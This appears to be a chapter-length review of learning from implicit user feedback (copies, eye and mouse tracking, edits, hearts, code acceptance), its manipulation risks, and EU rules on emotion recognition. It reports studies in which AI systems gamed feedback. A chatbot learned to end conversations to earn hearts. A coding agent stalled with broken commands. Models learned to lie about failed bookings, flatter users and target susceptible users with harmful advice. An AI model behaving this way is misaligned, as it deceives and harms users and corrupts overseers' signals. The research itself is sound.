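Suppose a user has a 0.6 probability (y) of liking a factual answer and the same probability of liking a casual reply. The user copies only responses they like, and the probability of copying a liked response (t) is 0.8 for the factual answer and 0.1 for the casual reply. If the user copies neither, the probability that they liked the factual answer falls to 0.23, but the probability for the casual reply falls only to 0.57. A simpler method that treats every uncopied response as disliked would label both 0.

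During training, the method counts the uncopied factual answer as 23% liked and 77% disliked. Two small networks estimate y and t, and the method alternates between updating the networks and recalculating the percentages. Wang and colleagues proved that if the percentages are right, training on them gives the same signal on average as knowing what every user liked.

That is a strong condition, because the copy rate gives only the product of y and t. If users copy 8% of some kind of answer, they may like 80% of those answers and copy 10% of the ones they like, or like 10% and copy 80% of the ones they like. More logs wouldn't distinguish these cases. The system needs further assumptions about how each probability depends on the text. Similarly, an observer can't separate β from the size of the reward without knowing one of them.

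The researchers tested the method on three datasets in which people or models had already rated the answers. They used the ratings to label each answer as liked or disliked, then simulated users who copied only some of the answers they liked. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true labels that each reward model explained.

| Dataset | Uncopied means disliked | Best existing alternative | ImplicitRM |
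|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer (helpfulness) | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback (overall quality) | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (severity of harm) | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

ImplicitRM did best on all three datasets, though its margin over the best alternative was small. On the safety dataset, its R² fell to 0.68 without the part that allows for users liking answers they didn't copy, and to 0.65 without the part that learns how readily users copy different answers. ImplicitRM helped most when users rarely copied the answers they liked. On UltraFeedback, its lead over the simplest method was about 0.65 when users copied 10% of the answers they liked, and about 0.10 when they copied 90%.

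Wang and colleagues also used the safety reward models to train two language models. On HarmBench, a test of responses to harmful requests, one of them scored 0.93 with ImplicitRM, 0.91 with the best alternative and 0.84 with the simplest method.

The safety result depends heavily on the simulation, in which "liked" meant harmless. Real users who ask for something harmful may well copy the answer, just as some users in Liu and colleagues' logs praised such answers. ImplicitRM treats every copy as approval, so it would learn to reward them.

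### Watching the mouse and the eyes

Mouse and eye movements can be recorded even when a user does nothing else. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, collected 1,336 question-and-answer tasks from 59 paid online workers. The workers chose a topic, asked chatbots at least three questions about it, and said which answers they preferred. About ten times a second, a website recorded the mouse's position and used the webcam to estimate where the worker was looking.

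The researchers used the 695 tasks in which workers compared two answers side by side. They trained reward models to predict the preferred answer, then used each model's predictions to train eight small language models through direct preference optimisation. GPT-4.1-mini scored the resulting answers from 1 to 10, and the last column shows how much this training raised the average score.

| Basis for the reward | Accuracy in predicting preferences | Gain in answer score |
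|---|---|---|
| Text of the answers | 55% | 0.12 |
| Eye movements | 61% | 0.11 |
| Mouse movements | 63% | 0.35 |
| Eye and mouse movements | 64% | 0.19 |
| Workers' stated choices | n/a | 0.11 |

(The reward models that used movements also took the length of the text into account.)

The most accurate reward model didn't produce the best language models. Adding eye movements to mouse movements raised the reward model's accuracy by about one percentage point, which is within the margin of error, but nearly halved the language model's gain from training. The researchers suspect that the reward model had fitted noise in the eye-tracking data. Even training on the workers' own choices led to a smaller gain than training on predictions from mouse movements, possibly because the training method could give more weight to confident predictions but counted every stated choice the same.

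Mouse movements were most useful for long answers, which workers had to scroll through. People tended to spend more time on answers they liked and to read further into them. With short answers, people often left the mouse elsewhere, and the reward model relied more on eye-tracking data.

These workers knew the website was recording them, and they had to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation and choose between answers. Some of the measurements also covered the time they spent marking their choices, which may have made mouse activity look more informative than it would be in ordinary use.

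The reward model also can't score an answer nobody has read, because it needs a record of how someone moved while reading it. Chang and colleagues point out that every new round of training would require showing users new answers and recording their movements again. A reward model based on text can score millions of new answers without anyone reading them, although in this study it did little better than guessing. The researchers also warn that their results could encourage companies to track people's mouse or eye movements without consent.

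### Describing a preference in words

A language model can also infer what a user wants and write it down. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, propose this for writing assistants, where people routinely change a draft before using it. Their framework, PRELUDE, treats the edits as the result of a hidden preference that the assistant has to work out. They implement it with a method called CIPHER:

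1. The user supplies a document to summarise, or notes for an email.
2. The assistant finds the most similar earlier tasks, combines the preferences it inferred from them, and writes a draft to suit.
3. The user edits the draft.
4. If the edits are small, the assistant stores the description it has just used. If they are larger, it asks a language model which preference would best explain them, and stores that instead.

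Because the language model never changes, the method takes little compute to run for many users and avoids the risk that retraining would undo the model's safety training. Users can also read and correct the description, which they couldn't do with millions of adjusted weights.

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER with GPT-4 playing the user. The simulated user had a different preference for each kind of document, such as bullet points for encyclopedia articles and an informal tone for emails about personal problems, and the assistant wasn't told which kind each document was. Across 200 documents in each of two tasks, CIPHER's drafts needed less editing than those of the other methods they tested, and its descriptions of the user's preferences were often close to the true ones.

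A simulated user who edits for one fixed reason is much easier to understand than a real one. A real user who turns a paragraph into three bullet points may like bullet points, like short summaries, or need that paragraph for a slide. CIPHER stores one explanation for each edit, without a probability, so it doesn't record that others were possible. It also treats an unedited draft as confirmation, even if the user was in a hurry.

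In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to infer people's motives from everything they do on their computers. They address the inversion problem, which Kleinberg and colleagues described for recommender systems. For example, a student who keeps asking a chatbot to do their homework may want to learn the subject but have too many other commitments. An assistant that learned only from the requests would get better at doing the homework.

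One system takes screenshots and has a language model describe what the person is doing. Another model groups these observations and proposes a motive for each group. The same observation can support several motives. The system then groups the motives from different days to find those that recur.

Nine people rated statements about themselves from −3 to +3. The inferred motives averaged 1.17 for revealing something important about who the person was, compared with −0.37 for statements from an earlier system that mostly reported facts. The motives scored slightly lower for accuracy (1.30 against 1.72), but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

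In a second test, twelve other people rated actions that an assistant proposed. Actions based on inferred motives scored 4.60 out of 7 for addressing people's underlying needs, while those based only on facts about the task scored 3.84. Both kinds scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness.

People also tend to accept vague statements about their own character, such as those in horoscopes. Zhao and colleagues didn't check whether participants would have given similar ratings to motives inferred from someone else's screen. The ratings of proposed actions are better evidence, because participants could judge the actions against a task they had to do. The system also made some mistakes. One participant said that several statements reflected who she was during spring break, when the system had observed her. Another enjoyed cooking with friends, which the system treated as a harmful distraction from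 his research. He agreed that the two competed for his time, but not that this was a problem.

### Training on what users say next

Jin and colleagues combine descriptions like these with training. In their main method, Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction, a language model first summarises each user's preferences from past conversations. When a user gives feedback on an answer, the model rewrites the answer to take the feedback into account. Training then raises the probability of the rewrite relative to the original, given the conversation and the summary of the user's preferences.

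Researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama on conversations from 1,268 WildChat users. Another language model compared Llama's answers with ChatGPT's original ones. The table shows how often it chose Llama's.

| Version of Llama | Better suited to the user | Better overall |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38% | 33% |
| Trained on rewrites made without feedback | 53% | 46% |
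| Trained on rewrites made with feedback | 55% | 52% |
| The same, with a description of the user in the prompt | 63% | 55% |

Feedback helped here, unlike in Liu and colleagues' tests on hard questions, but more than half of the overall improvement came from rewriting answers without feedback. Adding feedback raised scores by only about one point or less on two standard benchmarks that don't involve a particular user. It mattered more when the judge knew whom the answer was for, which fits the idea that much of the feedback is personal.

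The improvement also depended on filtering. A separate reward model removed rewrites that it scored below the original answer, and a further filter removed low-quality examples. Jin and colleagues found that training without filtering improved the user-based score by just 2.5 points, compared with 23.4 points with filtering. The logs therefore contain useful feedback, but the system relied on another model's scores of answer quality to find it.

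A second version of the method can learn from requests that drew no follow-up. It generates 64 answers and has a reward model rank them using the user's description. The trained model suited the user better than ChatGPT did 61% of the time when the reward model saw this description, and 53% of the time when it didn't. Ten people compared answers from the two versions with those of the original Llama, and preferred the new ones in 73% and 74% of cases.

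### Hearts and goodbyes

Meta has trained its deployed chatbot, Meta AI, to earn the heart reactions that people can attach to its messages (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). The researchers call these hearts implicit feedback. People give them deliberately, but often to end a conversation warmly, as they would with a friend.

Only about one message in a thousand receives a heart. The researchers trained a reward model on a million messages, 10% of them with hearts, to predict which ones users would love. They then updated the chatbot's policy using this prediction together with reward models for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts:

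| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts per 100,000 messages | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | n/a | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 110 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 128 | −16% | 2.8% |

The reward model predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when Meta tested them on users. But people gave hearts at the end of conversations, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one, and the chatbot learned to end conversations. With the highest weight on hearts, it sometimes said goodbye over and over to someone who was still typing. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Learning from approval can also teach a chatbot to flatter or manipulate people.

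The increase in hearts was greatest in role-play, relationship advice and companionship, where people already used them most. Someone who wants a spreadsheet formula has little reason to send a heart whether or not the formula works. Han and colleagues found that users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week, but these users may have liked the chatbot more to begin with.

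### Accepted and rejected code

Code-completion tools get a clearer signal. They suggest the next few lines, and the programmer presses Tab to accept them or keeps typing. This feedback is implicit, because the programmer is just trying to write a program, but it refers to one specific suggestion and arrives within seconds.

The company Cursor uses these responses to update its model's policy. According to Plushcap, a site that summarises company blogs, its developers wanted the model to make a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance was at least 25%. A reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent would have this effect, because a suggestion with probability p of acceptance is then worth

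0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A simpler approach is to leave the model unchanged and hide its weaker suggestions, as an earlier version of GitHub Copilot did. Cursor preferred to train the model to avoid making them.

In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers would have accepted about as many suggestions as before, with about a fifth fewer interruptions. The company could release a new version and collect the next batch of data within two hours, so the model kept learning from reactions to its own recent behaviour, whereas the models in Liu and colleagues' study learned from old reactions to other models.

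Whether a programmer accepts a suggestion can still be a misleading signal. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to building an open-source version, counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer hasn't pressed Tab within 10 seconds, so someone who is still reading carefully would teach the model that its suggestion was bad. A programmer may also accept code and delete it a minute later. GitHub's *The road to better completions* therefore reports how much accepted code people kept. A new model increased the number of accepted and retained characters by 20%, and the acceptance rate by 12%.

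The signal is less clear when the tool does larger jobs. Cursor also trains Composer, an agent that edits whole projects, on whether its edits survive and whether users send dissatisfied follow-ups. daily.dev, which summarises posts for programmers, reports that surviving edits rose by about 2% and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by about 3%. But the agent also learned to avoid negative rewards by not finishing the work: it issued broken commands and put off edits by asking unnecessary questions.

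### Noise, unusual users and the average

More data reduces random errors such as accidental copies, but it doesn't correct for some people reacting more often than others. Jin and colleagues inferred the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users from their conversations. About 50% preferred long, informative answers, 36% preferred concise ones, and the rest had no clear preference. Suppose a chatbot serves 100 people with the same split of preferences. Half of those who like concise answers complain about long ones, but only a fifth of those who like long answers complain about short ones. Long answers would draw 18 complaints and short ones 10, so a developer who minimised complaints would choose short answers, although more people prefer long ones. Data from a million users who complained at the same rates would make the developer more confident in this choice without correcting it.

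Learning from a wider range of people helps with part of this problem. Jin and colleagues trained one model on data from 1,268 users and another on the same amount of data from 10 users, and the first model was better. But even with a representative sample, training a single policy would still mean choosing between the 50% and the 36%. Using descriptions of individual users avoids that choice, but it requires storing personal information and relies on far less evidence about each person.

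A correction to the faulty database command should therefore change what the model tells everyone, while the request for a vegan recipe should change only the description of the user who made it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' automatic filter is a first attempt to separate these two kinds of feedback, and a human checker agreed with 86% of its decisions. A message such as "make it shorter" is harder to classify, because it could mean that the answer was too long for anyone, that this person likes short answers, or that they were in a hurry.

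## What goes wrong when a system can influence the feedback it learns from?

The delivery robot could earn more smiles without becoming more useful. If it plays a silly tune as it crosses the wet ground, the person at the window may smile at the tune and still get a muddy parcel. Or the robot might cross the wet ground every day until the person no longer minds, which would change the preference it was meant to serve. The person can also distort the feedback. Once they know the robot reads their face, they may scowl at it just to keep it away from their flower beds.

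### Approval without the benefit

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn thumbs-ups from simulated users. A thumbs-up is explicit feedback, but a chatbot could learn to produce smiles or return visits in the same way. In each round, the model talked to users played by language models, and training then made the answers they liked more probable and the ones they disliked less probable. The researchers chose four situations in which people might approve of something that is bad for them:

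| Situation | What earned approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Someone describes a harmful urge, such as taking drugs | Supporting the urge | Encourage it, and even advise on how to act on it |
| Someone wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the error | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the person out of the trip |
| Someone is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Persuading them, because the simulated users then enjoyed it | Leave out the drawbacks |
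| Someone asks a political question | Agreeing with them | Agree with even the most extreme views |

The model had already been through safety training and mostly behaved well at first. Harmful behaviour still emerged within a few rounds, even though the model explored only through the ordinary randomness of its answers. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

Most people wouldn't approve of a chatbot that encouraged their drug use, so the researchers repeated the first situation with a group in which only some users would. Each user had a background description, which portrayed the susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It did this even when the descriptions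 didn't reveal that the susceptible users were gullible.

Even such a small group can matter. Suppose approval gives a reward of +1 and disapproval −1. Giving everyone good advice earns 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 on average, and encouraging everyone's harmful urges earns −0.96. Encouraging them only in susceptible users, and giving everyone else good advice, earns 1. That is only 0.04 more than giving everyone good advice, but the reward rises by 2 in each conversation with a susceptible user, so training strongly pushes the model to change its behaviour in those conversations.

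Williams and colleagues added standard safety examples to the training data, but even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harm in conversations about harmful urges. The examples did improve the model's scores on public tests for flattery and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the model was safer. The tests were also of little use without the added examples, since the model scored the same after training as before when 2% of users were susceptible.

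The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but none of the four versions of this filter was consistently best. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the model from lying about tickets, but the model learned to discourage people from booking instead, which is harder to detect. In the conversations about politics and harmful urges, the filter caught much of the harm, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline examples that got through.

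When one of the trained models wrote out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful answers as good for the user, and it often showed a willingness to manipulate the user. The researchers caution that such reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. They also built the users' susceptibility into the simulation, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people would reward such answers.

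A milder version of this problem appeared in a real product in 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't report how much of the flattery came from the ratings alone.

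OpenAI's checks before release didn't catch the problem. Its automated tests generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases tracked flattery. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but the trial was a poor check because such trials measure success partly by thumbs-ups, which the company had just trained the model to earn. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive response from users. The company finished the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's forum, quotes its first statement, in which OpenAI admitted that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

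### When the system changes what people want

A system can also please people by changing their preferences. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If a recommender shows him one anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. He rates the first recommendation at −100 and each later one at +100, so three of them total +100. If the system plans at least three steps ahead and adds up the ratings Bob gives at each step, its best policy is to convert him.

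The usual formula for total reward can't represent Bob's change of mind, because it contains only one reward function. Carroll and colleagues therefore let the reward depend on the person's state of mind, θ:

Total = Σ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed over every step t

Here sₜ is the situation at step t, and aₜ is what the system does. A designer now has to decide which θ should judge each step. The researchers compare eight answers:

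| Whose judgement counts | Main objection |
|---|---|
| The person as they are at each moment | Rewards the system for making them easier to please |
| The person as they are at the end | Ignores any objections they had before the system changed them |
| The person as they were at the start | Can stop them from changing their mind, even for good reasons |
| The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping them develop further, and can still reward unwanted influence |
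| The person at each moment, with the system forbidden to alter how their preferences develop | May leave the system unable to do anything useful |
| The person now, ignoring all later effects | Allows influence that pays off at once, and makes the system less capable |
| An ideal version of the person | Somebody has to decide which version is ideal |
| Every version of the person, each of whom must be at least as well off as without the system | Often permits only doing nothing |

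Training a recommender on total clicks comes closest to satisfying the preferences a person has at each moment. When a language model is trained on people's comparisons of finished answers, the closest match is instead the preferences they have at the end of the interaction. This training can therefore reward the model for winning people over by flattering them or hiding information.

Even a system that serves a person's original preferences can have a reason to change them. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that serves this ambition will encourage him to write. Once he is a poet, he hates the life, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have wanted it to.

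Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't reliably help either. Carroll and colleagues study cases in which a person has two possible states of mind and can't return to the original one after leaving it. They prove that a system that adds up current ratings and plans far enough ahead will have an incentive to change the person if the changed person can be kept happier on average. But a system that optimizes only for the next click will choose clickbait, because its objective leaves out the later loss of trust. Avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored planning further ahead.

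Bob's ratings could also describe a change that most people would welcome. Someone working with a running coach might hate their first run, come to love running, and rate every later run highly. If the ratings are the same in both cases, no formula that uses only ratings can accept the coach and reject the recommender. Franklin and colleagues suggest that the missing information might come from people's preferences about how their preferences change. Someone may be happy to acquire a taste through practice but object to a feed that creates one without their noticing. A system would still have to learn these preferences from the person, and it could influence them too.

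### When people try to train the system

People also adapt to the system. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, distinguish naive users, who do whatever they enjoy most at the moment, from strategic users, who also consider what the algorithm will show them next. If U(Z, B) is the value of responding to item Z with behaviour B, a naive user chooses the B that makes U(Z, B) largest. A strategic user tries to maximise the expected total

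U(Z₁, B₁) + U(Z₂, B₂) + … + U(Z_T, B_T)

where later items depend on how the user thinks the algorithm will respond to earlier behaviour. Their beliefs affect what they do even if the real algorithm works differently.

The researchers tested this with 750 people and a music player they had built. After a warm-up session, they gave each participant one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned people's tastes. Those who read that it relied mainly on likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as often as those who read that it relied mainly on listening time. The descriptions didn't affect which songs the player chose, so better or worse recommendations can't explain the difference.

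The researchers had also told half of the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half only that the study would learn about people's music preferences. The two groups behaved differently on almost every measure, which suggests that many people were trying to improve their own recommendations, not simply doing what they thought the researchers wanted. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they did this on real platforms. Some ignored things they liked to avoid getting too many similar ones, browsed in private mode, or kept separate accounts for different moods.

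This can badly mislead a system that treats behaviour as natural. Suppose someone enjoys a cheesy song, and listening to it is worth 1 more to them than skipping it. They also believe that listening will fill their feed with similar songs, which would lower the value of listening by 3.2. Listening is then worth 2.2 less than skipping, and under the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 they skip the song 90% of the time. The system infers that they dislike the song, and that listening to it is in itself worth 2.2 less to them than skipping it. If the company then announces that a single listen will no longer affect the feed, the person will play the song 73% of the time, but the system will predict 10%.

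A listener who skips a song to teach the algorithm is giving explicit feedback, but in the logs the skip looks the same as one made out of boredom. To tell them apart, the system would need to know what each listener believes about the algorithm. A simpler system that just plays fewer songs like the skipped one may serve the listener who is teaching it better, because that is what they wanted.

### Does inferring utility avoid these problems?

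In principle, a system that infers what people want has less reason to cause the signals it learns from. A robot that tries to maximise smiles benefits from anything that causes them. But if a robot uses smiles as evidence of what people want, and knows that the silly tune makes them smile 95% of the time whether or not they mind wet ground, it gains nothing by playing the tune.

More generally, a robot that is uncertain about someone's utility can't expect any action to shift its beliefs in a chosen direction:

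Σ P(x | a) · bₓ(r) = b(r), summed over every reaction x

As before, b is the robot's belief before it sees the reaction x to its action a, and bₓ is its belief afterwards. A smile may raise the probability it gives to the person liking the wet path, but no smile would then lower it, and the average of bₓ, weighted by how likely the robot thinks each reaction is, equals b. The robot can therefore benefit from learning which path is better, but not from choosing actions just to get a favourable reaction. This assumes that its actions don't change what the person wants.

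A wrong model of the person can bring the incentive back. Suppose the person minds the wet ground as much as ten extra steps, but the robot starts each trip with equal probabilities for that and for their not minding it at all. Its model says that people smile at the crossing with probability 0.9 if they don't mind and 0.1 if they do, and leaves out the fact that the tune makes people smile.

| What the robot does | How often the person smiles | Robot's average estimate of the trip's value, after seeing the reaction | True value to the person |
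|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the dry path | Doesn't affect the estimate | −12 | −12 |
| Takes the wet path silently | 10% | −16.2 | −18 |
| Takes the wet path and plays the tune | 95% | −9.4 | −18 |

If the robot learns by trial and error which trips get the highest estimates, it will learn to cross the wet ground and play the tune. If it only plans ahead with its wrong model, it won't deliberately play the tune to raise the estimates, because it doesn't expect the tune to affect the person's reaction. The incentive returns when developers train a policy on the output of a mistaken inference, as they do whenever they train a language model against a reward model.

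Inference also doesn't settle which of a person's changing preferences to serve. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system that learns a reward model and then optimises it can end up serving the person as they were when it learned the model. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist at that point, the system would draw him back to conspiracy theories whenever he began to lose interest in them. Retraining might not help, because each time the system would learn from Bob after helping to preserve his views. Their analysis assumes that the system knows everyone's preferences and how they change, so the problem would remain even if inference were perfect.

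Learning more about each user can also make manipulation easier. The model in Williams and colleagues' experiment used people's backgrounds to identify the susceptible ones. The researchers expect the problem to get worse if companies train a separate model for each user.

### Consent and European law

If the person at the window never finds out that the robot has a camera, they can't refuse to let it read their face or explain that they were frowning at their phone. But telling people changes the data, as it did with the museum visitors, whose faces became easier to read. So designers can't assume that reactions they collected secretly show how people will react once they know about the camera.

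The European Union has banned some systems of this kind. Article 5(1)(f) of its AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, prohibits selling, putting into service or using AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The article makes no exception for consent. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the main reason for the ban is the power employers and schools have over workers and students. The Act also cites the weak scientific basis of emotion recognition.

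The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that detecting a smile or frown is allowed unless the system uses it to identify or infer an emotion. The Act's examples of emotions include satisfaction, so a warehouse robot that used workers' faces to estimate their satisfaction would probably break the law, even if its designers called the result a reward. The European Commission's guidelines interpret "workplace" to include recruitment. They also interpret the exceptions narrowly, so an employer can't use the medical exception to monitor stress or the safety exception to protect property.

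The ban does not cover written text, so an employer's chatbot could infer annoyance from what a worker types. It may not be allowed to infer annoyance from how they type, because the law firm Freshfields lists typing patterns as biometric data. It is less clear whether the ban covers robots that infer what a worker is about to do. Freshfields reports that the guidelines extend the ban to intentions, but the Future of Privacy Forum considers this uncertain because the article mentions only emotions. The guidelines are not binding, as Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*.

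The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Authorities have been able to enforce it since 2 August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the first post in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* series. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, left the ban in place.

Outside work and education, the Act classifies emotion recognition as high-risk instead of banning it. A delivery robot that inferred emotions from the faces of people at their windows would be high-risk. The 2026 amendment postponed the main requirements for such systems until 2 December 2027 but, according to the law firm VdA, not the transparency duties of those who use emotion recognition. Data protection law also applies in the meantime. In a 2022 case that the Future of Privacy Forum describes, Hungary's data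 protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in people's voices.
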